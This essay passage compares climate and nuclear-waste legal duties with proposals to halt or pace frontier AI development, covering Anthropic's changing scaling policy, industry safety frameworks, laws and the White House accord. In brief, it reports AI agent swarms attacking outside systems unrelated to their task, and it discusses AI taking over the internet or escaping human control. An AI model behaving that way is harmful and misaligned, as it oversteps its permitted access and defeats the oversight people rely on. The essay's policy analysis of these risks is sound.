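The excuse that others will carry on has worked better for a company. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions to 45% below 2019 levels by 2030, including emissions from customers who burn its products. An appeals court overturned the order in November 2024. Taylor Wessing's *Will the judgment of the Court of Appeal mark a pivotal shift* (2024) explains that the appeals court agreed Shell has a duty to reduce its emissions but could not determine a percentage. Shell could also meet a target by no longer reselling fuel it buys from others, and other companies could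 take over that trade. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Shell's chief executive, Wael Sawan, said a ruling would not reduce customers' overall demand for petrol or gas.

For both states and companies, the strength of this excuse depends on how much an actor's restraint reduces total emissions. When the Netherlands closes a coal plant, its own emissions fall, and total emissions usually fall too. If Shell stops reselling another company's petrol, drivers may burn just as much. If rivals replace 90 of every 100 barrels that Shell stops selling, its restraint removes 10 barrels from the market, and if they replace all 100, it removes none. The appeals court took a stricter view of investment in new oil and gas fields, which it suggested might conflict with Shell's duty.

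An AI developer that halts development is in a similar position to Shell. Some of its customers and staff would move to rivals, but those rivals would no longer have a competitor forcing them to hurry or new methods of its to copy. So the halt might slow the field somewhat without stopping it. The Shell ruling gives such a developer grounds to resist a court order that sets a specific number, but not to deny that it has any duty.

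The Dutch Supreme Court heard an appeal in May 2026 from Milieudefensie, the environmental group that brought the case. Milieudefensie (2026) argues that the duty must specify a 45% cut by 2030. The court must also consider how to assess effectiveness and causation when the defendant is a single company, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation*. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) expects the judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027.

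Two other courts have ruled on oil and gas in the meantime. In June 2026 a Paris court held that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from its customers' burning of its oil and gas (Sarliève 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). On 13 November Norway's Supreme Court invalidated production approvals for three oilfields. *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back* (Green 2026) analyses that judgment's requirements for environmental impact assessments. A company can count its customers' emissions, and a state can assess a project's effects, whatever their competitors do, so duties of this kind leave much less room for either excuse.

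### The world court's answer

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what states owe one another over climate change. Like the court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, it is not binding but carries considerable legal weight, according to IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations*.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 commits its parties to holding warming "well below 2°C" and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. In its 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice concluded that 1.5°C had since become the primary goal. It based this conclusion on decisions that the parties adopted together in 2021 and 2023, which it treated as agreements on how to interpret the treaty.

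No state can hold the world's temperature down by itself, and the court described the goal as addressed to "all parties as a whole". This could have left nobody in particular with a duty, as when people say that "the developers" ought to halt. The court avoided that result by giving each state duties of its own:

- It must submit successive climate plans, each more demanding than the last and reflecting its highest possible ambition.
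- It must make its best efforts to carry them out.
- It must cooperate in good faith to reach the collective goal. It need not conclude a new treaty, but it must genuinely try to arrive at some form of joint action.

The court held that states' plans, taken together, must be *capable* of limiting warming to 1.5°C, rejecting some states' argument that the content of their plans was entirely up to them. This reasoning is awkward because each state controls only its own plan. The most workable reading is that a state breaks the rule if its plan falls short of what it could reasonably contribute, even if other states' plans fall further short.

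The court made some allowance for inability. Rich states must do more than poor ones, and a state that lacks the resources to obtain and act on scientific information may not be at fault for failing to take preventive measures. But limited means "cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption". Some states had objected that because so many countries cause climate change, it is difficult, or even impossible, to hold any one of them responsible. The court replied that an injured state can invoke the responsibility of each wrongdoer separately.

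The court did less for future people. It described the present generation as trustees for later ones, but it treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting other duties rather than a duty in itself. The duties it found are ones that existing states owe each other.

### A limit the world is about to pass

The 1.5°C limit is the closest existing case to an unachievable global halt. On 21 October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) said in a report, summarised in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), that exceeding the limit was "imminent and unavoidable". Even in the most favourable scenario, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and then fall. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary, says that this scenario has a 66% chance of keeping the peak that low and about a 50% chance of returning warming to 1.5°C by 2100.

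To follow this path, the world would have to cut emissions from 2025 levels by 18% by 2030, 45% by 2035 and 69% by 2040. That means cuts of roughly 4% a year at first, then 8%, then 11%. Emissions have instead grown by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief. If countries fully carried out their current pledges, emissions would fall by 11 to 15% by 2035, at most a third of the necessary cut.

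In *The pursuit of 1.5°C endures as a legal and ethical imperative*, the climate scientist Rogelj and the international lawyer Rajamani (2025) argue that the limit still binds. In their view, crossing 1.5°C intensifies states' responsibility to cut emissions and makes adaptation more urgent (Oxford Faculty of Law, *Lavanya Rajamani co-authors article in 'Science' journal*). When UNEP's report came out, Rogelj (2026) acknowledged that staying within 1.5°C with little or no overshoot was "no longer achievable". He added that the remaining questions were how far temperatures would rise, for how long, and how to bring them down.

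This position is consistent if the limit includes two demands. The first is never to exceed 1.5°C, which will soon be impossible. The second is to keep any excess small and brief, which people can do to a greater or lesser degree. On Vranas's account, the second duty replaces the first, much as a late debtor owes the money with interest. On Bassford's account, the first duty may also survive, because states could once have fulfilled it. Neither account excuses a government for emitting more next year.

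Others have given up on the limit. UNRIC's *Climate* (2026), a page on the same report from the UN's information office for Western Europe, is headed "The 1.5°C goal of the Paris Agreement is no longer viable". RNZ's *Beyond 1.5* (2025) reports that protesters painted "1.5 is dead" over Charles Darwin's grave in Westminster Abbey in January 2025, although they were protesting against political inaction and presumably didn't want less effort.

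There is a serious case for dropping the 1.5°C limit. The Paris Agreement's wording is firmer about "well below 2°C", so states could reasonably concentrate on that. Returning to 1.5°C would require removing carbon dioxide from the air on a huge scale, and in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court thought it irresponsible to rely on this. If the limit becomes a promise to return to 1.5°C later, governments may also conclude that missing it has no consequences. UNEP has already had to redefine the path against which it measures their plans.

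The first two arguments make little difference to what states owe now. Even if states fully implemented their pledges, emissions in 2035 would be about 6 billion tonnes a year above a path that keeps warming below 2°C, so a government that gave up on 1.5°C would still have to do far more than it has promised. The third argument is harder to answer. Völkerrechtsblog's *Still Want to Retain the 1.5-Degree Target?* (2026) cites the IPCC's definitions, under which an overshoot of up to 0.1°C is limited and one of 0.1 to 0.3°C is high. UNEP's most favourable scenario is therefore already a high overshoot. If the return date later slips from 2100 to 2150, it will be hard to say what the limit still forbids.

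Hardly anyone in this dispute thinks more warming would be good, but someone could still call the full return to 1.5°C undesirable, for instance because governments would save more lives by spending the money on adaptation. That objection would apply even if carbon removal worked perfectly.

### Waste without a repository

Countries ran nuclear power stations for decades before any had a permanent place for the spent fuel, which stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Some legislatures responded with conditions much like a ban on new stations until the problem was solved.

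A Swedish law of 1977 barred the owner of a new reactor from loading it with fuel before showing how and where the waste could be stored with complete safety. The power companies quickly produced a design that sealed the waste in canisters deep in bedrock. The government asked for more drilling in 1978 and accepted the evidence in 1979. It did not approve an actual repository until 2022.

A 1976 California law bars new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission finds that the federal government has approved a *demonstrated* technology for permanent disposal of nuclear waste. In 1978 the commission reported that it could not make this finding, and no company has started building a new reactor in California since. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983, on the grounds that California was protecting itself against economic risk rather than regulating radiation safety, which was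 a federal matter.

Sweden accepted a convincing plan, so its condition delayed new reactors for about two years, while California's similar-sounding condition has stopped them for decades because it required a proven technology. An AI halt "until alignment is solved" could also be short or last for decades, depending on whether developers had to present a credible method or demonstrate one on a system as capable as the one they wanted to build. Requiring a demonstration would be much safer, but developers might be unable to provide one without first building the dangerous system.

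The American government took on a duty of result and failed to fulfil it. Under a 1982 law, it signed contracts with power companies to start taking their spent fuel by 31 January 1998 for a fee. It had no repository by then and argued that its duty depended on having one. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in 1996, and in 1997 barred the Department of Energy from using the missing repository as an excuse for its delay. The judges didn't order the department to collect the fuel, because the companies could claim compensation under their contracts. The government has since paid them more than $10 billion. Its inability to take the fuel didn't cancel its duty, but changed it from removing the waste to paying for storage where the waste already was.

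That outcome protects the companies better than it protects future people, who have no contract and can't sue. A later case did concern future people. It challenged the EPA's 10,000-year radiation limits for a planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The National Academy of Sciences had found that the largest doses might come much later and that experts could assess the site for about a million years. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year period because Congress had told the agency to follow the Academy's advice. The agency then extended its limits to a million years, with a looser limit after the first 10,000, but the repository has not been built.

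Finland had no repository for its nuclear waste, so it imposed a dynamic duty to create one. In 1983 its government set a timetable under which the power companies would choose a site by 2000 and start disposal around 2020. The companies also had to pay into a fund in advance. They chose the site on time and built tunnels and a disposal plant, but missed the target for starting disposal by several years. The duty was useful long before anyone could fulfil it, because officials could check the companies' progress against each deadline.

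Spent nuclear fuel can sit in steel and concrete casks for decades with little danger, so delays in building a permanent repository have mostly cost money. A developer that trained a dangerous AI system before learning how to control it might have no comparably safe way to store it. The developer could leave the system switched off, but would have to resist commercial pressure to run it and keep others from stealing it.

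### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are alive now, so the duty to prevent it doesn't have to rest on the claims of people not yet born, and Parfit's problem doesn't arise for these victims. The people deciding whether to halt would be among the victims, whereas the first generation in Gardiner's problem escapes the harm it causes. Rival developers can also inspect, reward and punish one another. In these respects, a duty to halt has firmer support than a duty to store waste safely for the year 100,000.

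Partly meeting a climate target still helps, because every tonne of greenhouse gas adds a little warming. A country that makes half of its promised cut has usually prevented about half of the warming it promised to prevent. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, might happen all at once or not at all, but the *risk* of one could still build up by degrees. Suppose ten projects each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If four of them stop, it falls to 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, so a partial halt removes roughly a third of the risk. Suppose instead that only the first project to reach superintelligence matters, and that it has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe whoever runs it. If four projects stop, the other six will still get there, and the risk stays at 40% unless someone uses the extra time to make the systems safer. The climate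 rulings apply fairly well to the first situation but badly to the second, where the appeals court's reasoning about Shell's competitors fits better.

Judges in the climate cases also had numbers to work with. The Dutch courts had a range of emissions cuts that states had endorsed at successive conferences, and the German court had an estimate of how much the country could still emit. There is no agreed figure for how much frontier AI development the world can safely allow, or for one country's fair share of a halt. A court that found a duty to restrain AI might therefore reach the same result as the Shell appeal, concluding that the defendant had a duty but unable to say how much it required.

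The 1.5°C limit has a treaty basis that a global halt lacks. The International Court of Justice started from the Paris Agreement and from decisions that nearly every government had accepted. But part of its opinion rests on the customary duties to prevent serious environmental harm and to cooperate. The court held that the duty of prevention covers global harm with many contributors, which somewhat strengthens the argument of Druzin and colleagues that existing law applies to AI. Still, the court was discussing environmental harm, and it called the risk to the climate "indisputably established", which few people would say about the risk from superintelligence.

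Rogelj and Rajamani can treat the 1.5°C limit as still in force after the world crosses it because temperatures can come down again, at least in principle. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, nobody could undo the failure. A halt could still remain in force after smaller failures. If developers trained a forbidden model and nothing terrible happened, governments could switch it off and restore the limit, somewhat like bringing temperatures back down after overshoot. Since nobody knows in advance which violation would be irreversible, a missed AI target leaves less room for recovery than a missed temperature target.

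Cutting emissions mostly means replacing one source of energy with another, so it need not leave later generations short of power. A halt to frontier AI development is less desirable in this respect, because it might deny them medicines and wealth that have no obvious substitute. A long halt would also affect who is born, so by Parfit's reasoning the people born during it could not complain that it had made them worse off. Parfit's own answer to this problem would still count their poorer lives against the halt, while on Rawls's principle a generation owes its successors just institutions before wealth. People who are already alive and ill have the clearest complaint against a halt.

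Later generations would lose far less from a temporary delay than from extinction. Nick Bostrom made this argument in 2003 about delays to technology in general. If humanity would otherwise enjoy the benefits of advanced AI for 10,000 years, a ten-year halt removes a thousandth of that time, so it is worthwhile for future people if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 0.1 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the halt ends on time. It fails if developers never resume, or if whoever enforces the halt uses that power to entrench a bad government, because every later generation would bear the loss.

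## AI safety promises and the conditions attached to them

No court or treaty has ordered anyone to halt frontier AI, but several developers have promised to stop under stated conditions. A company can stop its own training runs, so such a promise avoids the main difficulty with a global halt. Since 2023, however, developers have attached more and more conditions about their rivals. One company's policy first included a narrow exception on the grounds that it could not act alone, and several companies' policies now contain some version of that reasoning.

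### How Anthropic's pause became a recommendation

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

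Even the first version had an exception. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions, in consultation with governments, if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 the company added a broader exception in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if any other frontier developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the overall risk. It would also acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate AI.

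In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, 2026). The stricter measures are mostly in the industry list, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

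| Version | What Anthropic undertook | How rivals affect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | To pause training if safeguards fell behind | Exception for an extreme emergency |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | To carry out its own plans and promote stricter ones for the industry | Commitments to delay apply only in certain competitive situations |
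| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same, and to "strongly consider pausing" in other cases | The same |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced version 3. The first was that tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that they were safe, but passing did not show that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and by the time such a study was finished, stronger models were available. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that the strictest safeguards might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action". As an example, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

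The company had introduced its third safety level by itself at reasonable cost, so it worried instead that higher levels, which it had not yet defined, might be impossible to meet. It could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, as some American states did with "proficient" under No Child Left Behind. It rejected this option because easy definitions would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

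Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every developer's safety commitments worthless. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

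### Did inability explain the change?

The 2023 promise gave Anthropic a choice between adequate safeguards and a pause. If D means that a model is dangerous, S that Anthropic has adequate safeguards for it, and H that Anthropic halts, the argument runs:

1. D → (S ∨ H)
2. D, but S is impossible.
3. So H.

The impossibility of the safeguards therefore can't excuse Anthropic from its promise to pause. The pause was meant for that situation, and Anthropic has always been able to pause. RAND's finding may show that no company can reach the highest level of security alone, but it doesn't show that a company without that security must keep training stronger models.

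Anthropic's real reason was that it judged pausing alone would make the world less safe. This is the disputed premise in the argument over whether a careful company should stop alone. Even if that premise is correct, a promise is supposed to hold when the person who made it later prefers another course. Otherwise Adams could have missed his appointment because he had found a better use for the evening.

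Most people accept an exception when keeping a promise would cause serious harm. In Plato's *Republic*, a man who has borrowed weapons from a friend need not return them if the friend has gone mad. Anthropic could claim a similar exception for a pause that would hand the lead to reckless rivals. But Plato's borrower can see that his friend is mad, while Anthropic was predicting how its rivals would behave in a situation that it said had not yet arisen. The policy already contained a narrower exception for that situation.

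Whether Anthropic broke a promise also depends on what it had promised and to whom. The company says it always meant the policy to be a living document. Under the current rules, its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Because the company can amend the policy this easily, the policy binds it only until the next amendment. Anthropic probably did not violate the written policy, because it made the change before the condition for a pause had clearly arisen.

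Some outsiders may have received a stronger assurance. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it could not later change course, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter replied that the company's employees had told them exactly that more than a dozen times and had invited them to hold the company to it. If so, the revision did break an assurance, at least to people who had relied on it. On Bassford's view, only someone with the right to release Anthropic from the assurance could have done so, and nobody had asked these people.

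### What the current version still promises

Anthropic (2026) still listed its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) as the current policy on 2 December 2026. Most of the policy's remaining commitments to delay apply to what it calls a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses a threshold for automated AI research. A model would cross this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, probably because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further.

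Doubling the speed means making two years of normal progress in one. If developers normally triple both the computation they use and the efficiency with which they use it each year, they advance by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 per year. At double the speed, they would advance by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not meet this part of the definition, even if progress would have slowed dramatically without AI tools. AI systems could therefore be doing a large share of the research without triggering the commitments to delay.

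The policy then separates cases according to what rivals are doing. The last row of this table follows from the other two.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no rival is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
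| A rival is close, and its precautions are weak or unknown | No commitment to delay |

The last row describes the race that worries supporters of a halt, and Anthropic has promised least there. The company says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the commitments do not cover, but it could still decide against a pause. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

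The commitments could support a joint halt. If every rival verifiably stopped, Anthropic would have clear evidence that nobody else was close to a highly capable model. The first row would then apply, and Anthropic would have to delay until it could make a strong argument for safety. This is close to the readiness to cooperate that Felix Pinkert requires, although Anthropic's own executives would judge whether the argument was strong enough.

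Anthropic has also accepted some duties that resemble the substitutes Vranas thinks people owe when they can't do what they promised. If the company goes ahead with a risky model partly because rivals' models pose similar risks, it must publish a comparison with its rivals, explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the trust must both approve the risk assessment. These duties don't require the company to stop, but it can fulfil them whatever its rivals do.

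Alongside the policy, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals that it describes as "ambitious, yet achievable" and not as hard commitments. It says it will try not to weaken a goal "simply because we are unable to achieve" it, which resembles the rule in the covenant on economic and social rights against deliberately moving backwards. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company had only moderate confidence of succeeding by January 2027, but it finished in October 2026. That is encouraging, but a list limited to achievable goals leaves out the safeguards that one company cannot achieve alone.

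### Seoul and the other developers

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four others joined later. Each company agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

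The Seoul text makes no exception for cases where a rival is careless, so on its face it is firmer than any version of Anthropic's policy. But each company sets its own thresholds and may take "other relevant risk factors" into account. A developer could therefore decide that a model's risk is tolerable if rivals already impose a similar one. That would comply with the commitment's wording, although few people reading it in 2024 would have expected it. Companies have come to interpret the unchanged text more leniently.

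Governments promised less at the same summit. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks and to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris declaration contained no such thresholds.

Other developers' frameworks refer to rivals in different ways:

- **OpenAI** wrote in April 2025 that it might reduce its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm this rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the rival.
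- **Google DeepMind** wrote in February 2025 that some precautions have little value unless the whole industry takes them. Its adoption of its own framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".
- **Meta** wrote in February 2025 that it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and could not be made safe. If a rival's model already made the same catastrophe possible, Meta's would no longer be unique.

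OpenAI's conditions limit how far standards can fall. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 90 on a hypothetical scale and a rival releases a dangerous model whose safeguards score 60. OpenAI could lower its own to 61 but not to 60, because they must remain stronger than the rival's. If every other developer followed the same rule, standards would not keep falling towards zero, but the least careful company would largely determine everyone else's. Google DeepMind's wording sets no such limit.

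Each company can maintain its safeguards, or stop, whatever its rivals do, and none of these three clauses states otherwise. In the clauses, the companies judge that doing so would achieve too little, which is similar to Shell's argument that other companies would sell the fuel instead. Because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published their conditions, a company that later relied on its condition would not be breaking the promise in its framework, but this would be harder to reconcile with what the company had promised in Seoul.

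### Laws that hold developers to their word

Ordinary law gives these promises only limited force. A court generally enforces a promise as a contract only if the other side gave something in return, and most of the public gave Anthropic nothing. A regulator could treat a false safety claim as deceptive marketing. Investors can also sue a listed company over misleading statements. Anthropic was listed on 19 November 2026, after what *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) calls the largest initial public offering on record. But a company that announces a change of policy has not necessarily lied about the old one, and courts often dismiss claims based on vague statements of good intentions.

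California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

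SB 53 does not require a developer to pause, but a company breaks the law if it says in its SB 53 framework that it will pause in certain circumstances and then carries on. The company can avoid this by amending the framework, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A cautious lawyer might also advise it to promise less from the start. Anthropic handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so a pause described only in its Responsible Scaling Policy may have no legal force under the act.

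The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models more directly. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", so its provider must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. If a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict sales, or withdraw the model from the European market. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

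A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a company may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. This commitment is the nearest thing to a legally supported promise to stop, and it applies whatever competitors do. However, the company defines what is acceptable and has to justify its definition to the Commission.

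The Commission's powers also have a geographical limit. It can keep a model out of Europe, but it can't order an American company to switch off a training run in Texas. The act excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer that used a powerful model only inside its American laboratories might largely escape it. Europe can therefore only make continued development less profitable, which may lead a developer that values European customers to slow down.

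### A bill that would impose a halt

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected that it would criminalise today's AI. The bill has not become law, so it is not legally binding.

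If Congress made the halt law, American developers would have a duty they could all fulfil, because each would only have to stop its own work. They would no longer need to trust one another, since the law would apply to every competitor in the country. But the halt would be unilateral unless other governments passed similar laws, and Chinese developers could carry on. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. That ban would target the most dangerous form of acceleration and let more of the industry's ordinary work continue.

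### From halting to pacing

During 2026, pacing became the main proposal from within the industry. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down, not a halt, and developing that ability is the kind of preparation a dynamic duty would require.

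Amodei took up the idea in September. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about how to align dangerous ones. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His original objection was therefore that a pause was useless, not that it was unachievable. By 2026 he believed that researchers could make good use of extra time and urgently needed it. AI systems were speeding up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

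The essay set out three steps. First, a single company could give independent evaluators nearly the same access as its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries could agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, though some agreements would raise legal problems and need government support. Third, democratic governments could seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

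This plan avoids much of the confusion about who should act. Anthropic can't say it is unable to admit evaluators, and it doesn't claim it can arrange a global agreement alone.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules.

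"Morally binding" is a fair description of a promise without legal force, but it doesn't indicate how much the companies promised. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) criticizes the accord for leaving them free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. All six can easily keep such a promise, and it would be hard to prove that one of them had broken it. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, oversight defined by the companies needs more outside checking than the accord guarantees.

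In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on recursive self-improvement, and government power to block models whose safeguards were inadequate for their capabilities. A law based on these principles could force a developer to stop a particular training run. Lifland supports the power to block models, although he thinks officials would have to make contested judgements because the science of risk assessment is so poor. He would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

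Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but both think liability alone is not enough. Reasonable care is a duty of conduct that courts mostly enforce after someone has been hurt, and a lawsuit might not be possible after the worst kind of AI catastrophe.

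In the same essay, Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. This is also a promise, and he attached no condition about rivals. Omitting one is consistent with the company's case against stopping alone, because a careful leader has little advantage if nobody can build AI safely. The promise's weakness is that it depends on what Anthropic believes, and a company that makes its money from AI has strong reasons to keep believing that AI can be safe. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that companies can make the risks very small.

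### How much time the voluntary steps gain

Anthropic took three steps of its own at the end of November. It postponed training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ortutay reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Finally, it agreed to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help develop stronger ones, which is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

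None of these steps is a halt. A company that postpones one training run can continue its other research, and a company that doesn't sell a new model may still use it internally. Besides the delays to AI research that came up in the dispute over stopping alone, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated the delay to a later milestone, the automation of nearly all white-collar work:

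| Step | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day wait | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Six-week training delay while research continues | AI reaches dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

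The six-week delay probably achieves so little because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the postponed training run benefits from those improvements. A waiting period has a larger effect because it interrupts the process by which each model speeds up work on the next.

The estimates for the longer wait are generous because they assume the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Congress is unlikely to pass such a law within weeks, and companies would probably resist one that broad.

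Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The 60- to 90-day wait would postpone the date when AI fully automates AI research by about two months, which is a sixth of one year or a twelfth of two. The 14-day wait would postpone it by about 4% of a year, and the six-week training delay by less than 1%. Anthropic's voluntary delays would therefore provide only a small fraction of an extra year, but they may still be worth taking because a few days' delay does the world little harm and the company also uses the time to improve its security.

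### Steps towards a halt, or a replacement for one

Someone who accepts a dynamic duty to make a halt possible should judge these measures mainly by the obstacles they remove, not the days they gain. By that standard, embedded evaluators may be the most valuable. If a developer claimed it had stopped training, its rivals would want confirmation from someone they trusted, and evaluators inside the company could provide it. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They would help much more if OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers admitted them too, because companies usually doubt their rivals most.

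The 14-day wait is somewhat useful as practice in holding back a powerful model, which is partly why Lifland welcomes it. Postponing the training run is similar practice, but it removes none of the obstacles between companies or governments.

As further preparation, Anthropic announced in October that it would publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It will be easy to check whether Anthropic meets the deadline, but the framework would count as progress only if it helped governments or rival companies do something they can't do now.

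Amodei probably does not regard any of this as preparation for a halt, since he wrote in November that pausing was both undesirable and infeasible. On that view, pacing is the right target in itself rather than a substitute for a halt. People who want a halt can still use what he builds, because an evaluator who can confirm a 14-day wait could also confirm a longer one.

Modest measures could do harm by satisfying the demand for stronger ones. After the White House meeting, Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". If most politicians agree with Sacks, the accord has made a halt less likely. A weak federal law could do more harm if it also prevented states from passing stricter laws. Amodei opposes this and wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.

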